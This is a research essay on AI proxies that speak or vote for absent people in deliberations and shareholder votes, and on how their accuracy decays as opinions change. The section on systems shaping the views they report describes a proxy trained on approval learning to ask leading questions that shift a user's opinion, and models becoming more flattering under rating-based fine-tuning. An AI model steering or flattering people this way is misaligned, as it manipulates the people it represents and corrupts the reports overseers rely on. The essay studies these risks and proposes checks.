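The result may not carry over to policy views either. People can keep wanting AI to be honest and concise through almost any change in their opinion of a particular system, and no party campaigns against those qualities. But people change their views on the voting age or asylum in response to elections, scandals and what their own side is saying. A proxy also has to rank specific drafts, and someone can keep the same general outlook for years while changing their mind about which draft fits it. And the result depends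 on who came back, since the 530 were about a third of the original 1,500 participants.

In the Dutch study by Jia and colleagues, digital twins came closest to the spread of people's later answers in areas such as family, religion, and politics and values, and did worse on personality and leisure. This fits the idea that some subjects stay predictable for longer, but it doesn't measure change, because the twins had no earlier answers to the same questions.

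### What a rate of change does to a proxy

Suppose a proxy is right about a share $a$ of its person's positions at the interview, and a share $c$ of positions changes each month. Ignoring lucky matches, where the person moves to a position that the proxy had wrongly given them, the share still right after $t$ months is

$$A(t) = a(1-c)^t$$

With $a$ at 80% and $c$ at 2%, the proxy is right about 63% of the time after a year. If a new interview every three months brings the proxy's accuracy back to 80%, it never falls below about 75%.

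These numbers are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the second, which is uncertain. In Kirk and colleagues' data, the 8% who didn't endorse their old statement would correspond to a change rate of about 0.4% a month over the 22 months. If every edit counts as a change, the rate is about 2.8% a month.

| Months since the interview | 0.4% change a month | 2% a month | 2.8% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
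| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 79% | 75% | 73% |
| 6 | 78% | 71% | 67% |
| 12 | 76% | 63% | 57% |
| 24 | 73% | 49% | 40% |

At the lowest rate of opinion change, quarterly interviews are hardly worth the time, and a better first interview would help more. At the higher rates, a proxy that hasn't been updated for two years is wrong more often than right. It would be sensible for a service to estimate the rate for each topic by re-asking a few users before deciding how often to interview everyone.

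### What a frozen proxy leaves out

Groups that used the Habermas Machine became less divided, so it might seem that a service could make up for a missed discussion by shifting every proxy's position by the average effect of discussion.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyses three large deliberative polling events and finds that participants changed places relative to one another rather than simply moving together. Someone who began as one of the stronger supporters of a proposal might end up among the weaker ones. People with extreme first answers also tended to give more moderate second ones, but this happened almost as much in the control conditions, where deliberation can't have caused it.

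Averages can also hide changes of opinion completely. In the South Korean poll on the Shin-Kori reactors, 59.3% of those who took a side wanted to resume construction before the three-day session and 59.2% did afterwards. The published shares could be the same whether nobody changed their mind or a hundred people did in each direction. This hardly matters to a pollster, but keeping proxies accurate requires knowing which people changed.

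*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5 argued against people's positions. After each message, people rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100. Of the 84 conversations in this analysis, 44 ended with an average shift of about 4 points and 40 with an average shift of about 44. The people who shifted more did so early, then moved partly back. A proxy that applied the overall average of about 23 points to everyone would be wrong by roughly 20 points for both groups. The split might be less sharp in a discussion among five neighbours than in a conversation with one persistent AI persuader.

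### Whether models can predict who will change

A model is useful here only if it predicts people's views better than the assumption that nobody changes their mind. That assumption requires no model, and in many settings it is right most of the time because people usually keep their views.

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. Eight models read a post and one reply, and judged whether the reply had changed the poster's view. They were wrong 41.1% to 46.1% of the time. The researchers had matched each successful reply with an unsuccessful one, so always guessing "no change" would have been wrong 50% of the time.

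The models therefore do better than always guessing that people won't change their minds, but only on a sample in which people changed their minds half the time. The last column below shows how the results would look if one argument in ten succeeded and the models made each kind of mistake at the same rate as before.

| | Real changes missed | False changes reported | Wrong overall, half change | Wrong overall, one in ten changes |
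|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 62% | 27% | 44% | 30% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 43% | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 75% | 46% | 69% |
| Guess "no change" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 10% |

Even GLM-4.7, the most cautious of the eight models, would beat the guess only if more than about 41% of arguments changed someone's mind. The models also favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas replies that brought in new material were more likely to persuade the posters.

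Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, ran a test closer to a proxy's job. They asked 391 people in the UK to rate their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs on a five-point scale, before and after reading three comments on each topic. Six models then predicted each person's second answer, given the first answer, demographics and personality scores. The average error ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B. Guessing that nobody changed their answer would give an average error equal to the average size of the real changes, so that guess would have beaten all six models if the average change was less than 0.64 points.

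The models' mistakes suggest that the guess would be hard to beat. The models predicted many small changes, whereas people more often kept their original answer and made bigger changes when they did change it. Bigger or newer models were not reliably better, and demographic and personality details didn't consistently help. Without the person's real first answer, the predictions failed altogether. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which each round of a simulated discussion starts from the previous round's slightly wrong views and so moves further from any real person's views.

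Training on real discussions helps. *DEBATE* recorded the private opinions of 2,788 Americans before and after three short conversations with different partners. Without fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B's predictions of the size and direction of people's opinion changes were off by an average of 1.73 points on a six-point scale. Fine-tuning on other groups' conversations cut this error to 0.90. That is a large improvement, but the study compared the models with random noise and a simple averaging formula, not with a prediction that nobody would change their mind. Fitted to private opinions, the formula gave about 92% of the weight in each conversation to the person's existing view. After three conversations, the starting view still has about 79% of the weight, so the best simple description is that these people mostly kept their original opinions.

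### Proxies that update themselves

A proxy could try to keep up by reading the discussion and revising its person's view, but it may change a view the person still holds. In an example from *DEBATE*, one participant firmly disagreed that mainstream news organisations do a good job, and still did after three conversations. A model that played this person but had not been fine-tuned wrote of "a change of heart" and finished at the opposite end of the scale. The fine-tuned model stayed close to the person's real view.

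Errors like this don't affect everyone equally. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* found that pairs of agents usually moved toward a particular position on each topic after a single round, and that agents further from that position moved more. A proxy could therefore drop a person's unusual view almost at once, though people who already agree with the model would notice little change.

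The agents' shifts in opinion may not be a response to the arguments. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* compared debates among agents with "sealed monologues", in which each agent saw only its own messages. For five of the six models, the group's final opinion was nearly the same in both conditions. The researchers also simulated the Shin-Kori session. The real panel's split barely changed, but the agents' split moved by up to 18 points, and every model finished with a majority for halting construction.

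The same study shows how a mistaken update could become permanent. The researchers gave agents an argument against their current position and varied its label. Fewer agents switched sides when the argument was labeled as another participant's than when it had no label, but 81% to 93% switched when it was labeled as the agent's own earlier argument. If Callum's proxy guesses that Marek has persuaded him and saves the guess as Callum's view, it is likely to treat the guess as Callum's own words from then on. A proxy should at least store its predictions separately from what its person has said.

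### When the system shapes the view it reports

In the cases so far, the person's view has changed for reasons unconnected with the proxy. But a proxy also interviews the person, chooses which news to pass on and explains what happened in the group. In doing so, it can move the person's view toward what it reports, which makes its reports more accurate.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll and colleagues set out the general problem. Most methods for training AI to do what people want assume that what they want stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues instead let preferences change over time, partly in response to the AI:

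$$\theta_{t+1} \sim T(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is what the person wants at time $t$, $s_t$ is the situation, $a_t$ is what the system does, and $T$ gives the probability of each possible next preference. Because $a_t$ affects $\theta_{t+1}$, a system rewarded for satisfying the person can get that reward by changing what the person wants.

Suppose a service trains its proxies to earn users' approval. When Callum is asked neutral questions, he keeps his conditional view, which is hard to predict, and approves of 80% of what his proxy writes. If the questions are leading, he drifts into supporting votes at 16 in all elections, which the model would have written anyway, and his approval rises to 95%. Training therefore favours leading questions, even though nobody at the company intended this, and Callum is happier with the result.

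Judging the proxy by Callum's original view would remove that incentive, but it would also penalise a proxy for passing on a good argument that changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what the system should aim for, and each either risked unwanted influence or made the system too cautious to be much use. Outcome equivalence leaves the same gap when it treats a person's preferences as fixed.

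In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning models on people's ratings made them more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend, each by about half a point on a ten-point scale. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations in which the model did more of either. A proxy trained on approval would probably change in the same way. *DeliberationBench* (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy questions with language models. On a scale from 0 to 10, their views moved by an average of 0.94 points on one set of questions and 1.30 on another. Some of that movement must be ordinary inconsistency, but a proxy's interview is also a conversation with a language model about policy, so it may change people's views too.

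Some evidence points the other way. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) tested an AI system that helped people reflect before a group discussion. From the start of the study to the end of the discussion, their opinions moved by an average of 0.73 points, compared with 0.76 for a static version and 0.79 in a control group, and the direction of change did not differ either. An AI can evidently ask people about their views without moving them further than they would have moved anyway. Unlike a proxy that the company trains on approval, though, that system was not rewarded for getting particular answers.

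*DeliberationBench* also suggests monitoring influence by comparing how opinions change after an AI conversation with how they changed in earlier deliberative polls on the same questions. A service could run this check on its interviews. If users' views move in a direction that the views of well-informed groups did not, someone should review the questions the proxies are asking.

### What each remedy costs and catches

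The costs below assume interviews of ten minutes and approvals of two.

| Remedy | Cost | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated memories | Almost nothing | Old views that contradict newer ones | Changes the person never mentions |
| Expiry dates | Lost votes, or extra interviews | Views too old to rely on | Notes that were wrong from the start |
| Interviews every three months | 40 minutes a year | Changes from life and news, and some initial errors | The effect of a particular discussion |
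| Abstaining when unsure | Lost influence | Missing or weak views | Confident mistakes |
| Approval before important votes | Two minutes a vote, and delay | Any of the four causes, if the person reads the arguments | Mistakes the person approves in a hurry |

Dated memories are still worth having, because the other remedies work better with them. Setting an expiry date, for example, requires an estimate of how fast views change. If a proxy starts at 80% and should stop voting once it falls below 70%, its notes expire after about six and a half months if views change at 2% a month, but after nearly three years at 0.4%. Expiry is also wasteful, because seven in eight of the positions that expire at that threshold haven't changed.

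Abstaining works only if the proxy can detect when it has too little information. Low and colleagues found that opinions written from memory were similar to one another, which suggests that Habermolt's agents often joined discussions when they should have stayed out. A stricter rule could require a dated statement from the person on the question before the proxy joins.

Approval is the only remedy in the table that can account for the effect of the discussion, but much depends on how the proxy asks for it. If it sends Callum its ranking with an "approve" button, he will probably press it, for the same reasons that 92% of people endorsed their old statements. Silence can't count as approval either, because few users review what their agents have done (eight of 91 on Habermolt had ever revised an opinion). The proxy should send him the drafts and the main arguments, ask him to rank the drafts,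 and only then show him how it would have voted.

The arguments should be in the other participants' own words where possible, because a summary gives the proxy another chance to steer. They should also include reasons. In the deliberative polls that *Beyond Polarization* analyses, the support people voiced during discussions strongly predicted how opinions changed, and did so more strongly when they justified their arguments well. A message such as "three of five now prefer B" would leave out much of what might have persuaded Callum, and might pressure him to conform.

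This still isn't the same as taking part, because Callum and Marek can't respond to each other. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people's own budgets changed almost as much when a proxy spoke for them as when they spoke for themselves, but those participants followed the whole discussion, and two minutes of reading would probably have less effect.

### How to measure tracking directly

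A study could follow 900 people for a year on ten policy questions that are likely to be in the news:

1. Interview everyone and build their proxies. An AI interviews half of them, and the other half fill in a fixed questionnaire. If the two halves' views later diverge, the interview itself is shaping opinions.
2. Ask the questions again after a week. This measures the proxies' initial errors and people's inconsistency before much real change can occur.
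3. Each month, ask each person a random few of the questions, always before they see anything their proxy has written. Leave 100 people alone until the end of the year, in case repeated questioning changes views.
4. At six months, pick one question and assign people at random to join a live discussion of it, to read the main arguments, or to do neither.

Three versions of each proxy would predict the person's answers before they were collected. One would rely only on the original interview, one would get a new interview every three months, and one would update itself from the news and the discussion. The self-updating version could make each prediction with and without the month's news. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) used a similar method on an American survey with 16 waves during the Covid pandemic, varying the dates and events in the prompt while keeping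 each twin's personal profile the same.

For people who joined the discussion, the self-revising proxy would read what the others said and predict its person's final view. The others would partly have been responding to that person, so this is easier than representing someone who is absent. If the proxy fails here, there is little reason to trust it with the harder task. The proxy should also make predictions for people who did not join. A copy that never sees the discussion should make these predictions too, to measure how much the model drifts on its own, as in the control used by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues.

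The main result would be each proxy's improvement on the guess that people still hold the view they gave in their last answer:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{proxy's average error}}{\text{average error of the no-change guess}}$$

A score of zero means the proxy is no better than the guess, and a negative score means it is worse. *Change My View?* (2026) scores forecasts of persuasion in a similar way, but its baseline is the overall rate at which people change. The proxies should have the same last answer to work from, or the test would confuse knowing a person's existing views with tracking how they change. The study should also report how many real changes each proxy predicted and how many it predicted that didn't happen, since a proxy that never predicts change and one that predicts it too often could get the same score.

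If 2% of people changed their minds on a given question each month, about 190 of the 900 would have done so by the end of the year, enough to test whether proxies keep up. A less expensive first step would be to use the Dutch panel that Jia and colleagues used, whose members repeatedly answer the same core questionnaires. Researchers could give a model someone's earlier answers and test whether it predicts their next answer more accurately than simply assuming they will repeat their last one. This would cover changes caused by life events and news, but only the experiment with random assignment could measure what people miss by not attending.

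## What decisions proxies should be allowed to make

Callum's proxy may vote for a draft that he would have rejected after hearing Marek. The amount of harm depends on how the council uses the proxy's ranking.

| Use | What happens to the ranking | What an error does |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The council runs five proxies to test its procedure, then discards the result | The council may choose a worse procedure |
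| Advice | Callum receives a suggested ranking and approves or changes it | Callum can correct it, if he reads it |
| Binding vote | The council counts it as Callum's own | Draft A wins and becomes policy |

Habermolt falls between the last two. Its agents rank statements without asking their users first, but no decision depends on the result.

### Simulations that influence real decisions

Jarrett and colleagues intend their proxies only for simulation and say that real people must test any procedure a designer improves using the proxies. They trained the proxies to imitate people, including their biases, and not to be accurate or transparent. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) similarly says that simulations may support government officials in early planning but never replace them.

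This line is easy to cross by accident. Suppose the council simulates 1,000 residents to test its voting software, and 62% of them support votes at 16. A councillor then quotes the figure in a debate. The simulation has now influenced the decision, even though no proxy has voted. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) warn in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that even a provisional simulation gains authority once it enters the official record, and that developers may later calibrate new models against it.

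They add that accurate simulations can be dangerous too. A model of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government design better housing support or deport people more effectively. Inaccurate simulations are hard to detect because nobody observes what would have happened under a rejected policy.

Luo and colleagues therefore propose three preconditions:

- *No false neutrality.* Officials should not treat a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral technical finding. Developers need to check it against what members of the group report about their own lives, since historical records may reflect past discrimination.
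- *Participation.* The people being simulated should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and should be able to contest how officials interpret the results.
- *Accountability.* The record should name who made each important choice. Whoever commissions the simulation should not control its validation, and people affected by it need a formal way to challenge its use.

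A council that met these conditions would have to talk to many of the residents it had hoped to simulate, so using proxies would save it less. The extra work seems justified for decisions about asylum or policing, where the people affected often have little power to object. It would be excessive for testing whether a ranking screen is confusing, as long as the simulated opinions stay within the design team.

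### Advice that people can refuse

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a detailed but untested design for mediators in an advisory role. The AI drafts a group statement, but people have to ratify it and can veto it. Each clause links to the contributions behind it. To check a link, the software removes a contribution, rewrites the clause and compares the two versions. In each round, participants can challenge up to three clauses that misrepresent them, and people from underrepresented groups get extra challenges.

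A proxy could similarly show Callum which sentence from his interview led it to rank A above B, and he could object to that step.

In any advisory system, people may approve their proxy's recommendation without checking it, as the few revisions on Habermolt suggest. If nearly everyone does this, the advisory vote is binding in practice. A council could measure this in a trial with nothing at stake by showing some people the reverse of their proxy's ranking and counting how many approve it.

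### How a shareholder proxy would vote

Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose letting AI proxies cast real shareholder votes. People who save through a mutual fund have a stake in many companies, but the fund's manager usually casts the votes and knows little about what the savers want. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have begun to let some investors choose from a menu of voting policies, but only 2% of eligible investors in Vanguard's pilot did so. Shareholders put forward hundreds of proposals a year, and most investors have too small a stake for studying the proposals to be worthwhile.

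Under the proposal, investors would describe their background and their views on likely topics, partly in their own words, and update them from time to time. A language model would then estimate the probability that investor $i$ supports proposal $k$, given that investor's recorded preferences $x_i$. The fund would weight each estimate by the amount invested, $s_i$:

$$\text{support}_k = \sum_i v_i \, P(\text{yes} \mid x_i, k) \qquad \text{where} \qquad v_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

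Suppose Ruth, Joan and Marek are the only investors in a fund, and a company the fund owns shares in is voting on whether to publish its carbon emissions.

| Investor | Share of fund | Chance of a yes | Support, using probabilities | Support, rounding to yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 60% | 55% | 33% | 60% |
| Joan | 30% | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| Marek | 10% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 38% | 60% |

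Fulay and colleagues leave open whether to round and whether the fund should split its votes in proportion to support or cast them all with the majority. If it follows the majority, rounding changes its vote from no to yes.

In a large fund, the unrounded total is the better estimate if the model's probabilities are accurate, because rounding treats a 55% guess about Ruth as a certainty. But rounding gives Ruth a definite yes, which she can check against what she wanted more easily than 55% of a vote.

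After each vote, the proxy would tell its investor how it voted and why, and the investor could correct it. Fulay and colleagues suggest testing the proxies' accuracy by collecting investors' real votes on existing proposals. They also hope that proxies will eventually predict how investors would vote if they had time to study each issue, but those predictions would be much harder to check.

The 2% figure supports this plan but also points to a problem with it. Teaching a proxy takes more effort than choosing from a menu, so even fewer people might do it. A fund could enrol everyone automatically, but its proxies would then know little about most investors, who would not have agreed to be represented. Fulay and colleagues also call AI representatives "incorruptible", which is too generous. Someone has to choose the model, write its instructions and decide whether to round, and a fund manager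 who does this may care how the vote turns out.

The main alternative they discuss is an "investor assembly", in which about 150 randomly chosen investors would deliberate and write guidelines for the manager. It would leave out almost all investors, but its members would hear one another's arguments. Fulay and colleagues accept that proxies may work best as a complement to such assemblies.

### What a perfect proxy would still lack

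Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, set accuracy aside and ask what democracy would lose even if proxies worked well. They judge proxies by six democratic values:

- *Equality*: everyone has the same right to contribute.
- *Authorisation*: people control those who act for them and can hold them to account.
- *Participation*: taking part in politics is worthwhile in itself.
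- *Conciliation*: people with conflicting interests find compromises, and losers accept the result.
- *Transformation*: people change their preferences through contact with others.
- *Collective intelligence*: the group makes better decisions by pooling what its members know.

The most obvious loss is participation, since people don't develop civic virtue by having software vote for them. The best reply is that most people already take no part in most decisions. A proxy takes nothing away from someone who would never have taken part, but it does reduce participation if it leads others to stop. Fulay and colleagues worry that people who delegate could gradually lose both their understanding of decisions and their influence over them. They think small investors are a special case, because so few vote now and a proxy's explanations might interest them in the issues. A fund could test whether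 proxies encourage or discourage voting by offering them to a random half of its investors and comparing how many in each half later vote for themselves.

On conciliation, Lazar and Manuali argue that a losing minority has little reason to accept a result from a language model, because nobody can inspect how the model reached it. Supporters of proxies can reply that the count may be completely open, as with the Schulze method, but Joan can still dispute the votes being counted. If A beats B by three to two and one of the three votes came from Callum's proxy, she can fairly ask to hear from Callum.

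The council could answer Joan by publishing the result with and without proxy votes. Without Callum's proxy vote, A and B tie at two each, so everyone would see that the outcome depends on a prediction, and the council could wait for him to confirm it. If both counts produced the same winner, Joan would have less reason to complain.

Lazar and Manuali also doubt that proxies would be as varied as the people they represent, or would produce the new ideas that come from active political life. The similar opinions on Habermolt support the first doubt. Lazar and Manuali still think the experiment is worth running, because politicians often represent voters badly and a proxy might follow its person's wishes more closely.

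### Who answers for a mistake

If Callum's proxy votes wrongly, he can blame the company that built it, the company can blame his short interview, and the council can say it only counted the votes. Luo and colleagues describe the same problem with simulations and note that it can defeat legal claims. US discrimination law, for example, generally requires a decision that can be traced to an identifiable person or body. Fulay and colleagues say it is also unclear how fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in a client's interests, applies to AI proxies in shareholder votes, since lawmakers wrote most financial rules for human decision-makers.

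Clear terms could settle much of this in advance. Callum would consent to particular kinds of decision and could withdraw at any time before the count. A log would record the model, the notes it used and the reason given for each vote. The provider would be responsible if the proxy contradicted his notes, and the council would be responsible if it counted the proxy's vote after he had withdrawn. Callum would be responsible if the proxy correctly followed an instruction he had approved, as he would be if he gave a friend the wrong instructions.

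His actual case is harder, because the note was true but incomplete. If the proxy never asked about conditions, the provider should bear most of the blame, since it designed the interview. A log that included the interview questions would help show whether the proxy asked.

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) proposes a similar safeguard for online agents in general. Each agent would carry credentials stating what it can do and identifying a person or company responsible for it. Credentials would help after a mistake, but neither they nor a right to withdraw can undo a decision that has already taken effect. Decisions that are hard to reverse therefore need Callum's approval first.

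### Who controls the proxies

If one company ran a million proxies, a slight change to its model could move many votes in the same direction. Fulay and colleagues compare this risk with the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated traders worsened a fall in share prices by behaving alike.

Kapoor and colleagues expect large platforms to control most online agents by default, because they already have the users, data and money. An agent that knows someone well could steer them toward what suits the company, and switching would mean starting again with an agent that knows nothing about them. A political proxy might be especially hard to leave, because it could hold years of a person's opinions.

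Their alternative is an "agent advocate", which acts only for its user and could run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud. This would require capable models and computing power that the platforms don't own, shared technical standards, and competition rules to stop platforms from blocking outside agents. Kapoor and colleagues concede that many people may prefer the convenience of a platform, that a company that starts out loyal might not stay loyal, and that nobody has fully solved how to make an agent loyal.

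User control would reduce surveillance and lock-in more than it would reduce shared bias, because a million people could still run the same open model on their own laptops. One safeguard against shared bias would be to run each person's notes through several models and ask the person to decide whenever the models disagree.

### Where the public and the stakes allow it

Anthis and colleagues found opinion evenly split between proxies and human discussion, but there is little other evidence on public acceptance. Luo and colleagues cite a 2026 poll in which only 26% of US voters had a positive view of AI, although people who dislike AI in general may still want a proxy.

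Elections offer some evidence about a related idea, the AI politician. Gudiño-Rosero notes that AI politicians, including SAM in New Zealand and Leader Lars in Denmark, got more attention from the media than from voters. In Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, support for an "AI mayor" fell in later elections, and it received only 516 votes in 2022. But each of these was a single system meant to listen to everyone, and people might feel differently about a proxy they control.

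Residents seem more comfortable with AI that helps run a consultation. According to Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026), people at two workshops in 2025 supported trying such tools but wanted accurate data, accessible support and openness about how the council used them.

The case for letting proxies cast binding votes is strongest where a person has asked for a proxy, the alternative is a representative who knows even less about their views, and the proxy's error rate can be measured against real votes. Shareholder voting comes close to meeting these conditions, at least for investors who opt in. Votes on criminal law or asylum do not, because the stakes are much higher and the people most affected may have no vote. Lazar and Manuali similarly argue that equality and authorisation matter much more for the use of state power than for rules about how chatbots should talk.

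### Helping people take part themselves

AI can also make it easier for people to speak for themselves. In the October 2026 trial *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three discussed policies such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and a third set watched an unrelated video.

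Discussions after the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than those after the video, and 0.27 higher than those after solitary writing. This means about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed, where the gain over the video was 0.38 standard deviations. Groups whose members initially agreed did about equally well in all three conditions.

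The same language model guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so its scores might have been biased towards the kind of reasoning it had encouraged. The researchers compared its scores with another model's and had people check 108 messages, and both checks supported the scores.

The chatbot also led people to reconsider earlier. Before the discussion, 30.1% of those who talked to it had changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17.4% of those who watched the video, but the total change was similar by the end. The chatbot could therefore be useful for someone who can't attend, such as Callum, who could have the same seven-minute conversation before his proxy votes. Nobody has tested whether this would bring his view closer to the one he would have reached in the group.

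In the Camden trial, the council and Demos used software to involve more people without giving anyone a proxy. After a panel of 41 residents had discussed adult social care, more than 550 people commented on the emerging ideas. Thirty panel members then returned to write what they expected from individuals, communities, care workers, the council and central government. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) reports that 83% to 97% of them supported each set of expectations, above the 73% threshold the panel had chosen for consensus.

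The delivery budget was £31,500, excluding staff time and evaluation. One of the platforms could predict how residents would vote on ideas they hadn't seen, but Camden Council did not use these predictions because it had unresolved technical questions with the provider.

For part of the panel's discussions, software prompted quiet participants in place of a human facilitator. Demos found that 83% to 93% of participants felt able to share their ideas in these sessions, but it observed long silences, and several people thought 10 to 15 minutes without a facilitator was too long. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether meeting in person would have worked better. Participation was also uneven, as 67% of the people who answered the opening question were women.

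A night worker like Callum could have answered the open questions at any hour, but he might have missed the panel's live sessions, where residents wrote the final text. The council could ask people in his position to comment on the draft before the last vote, so that the panel can respond to their current views.
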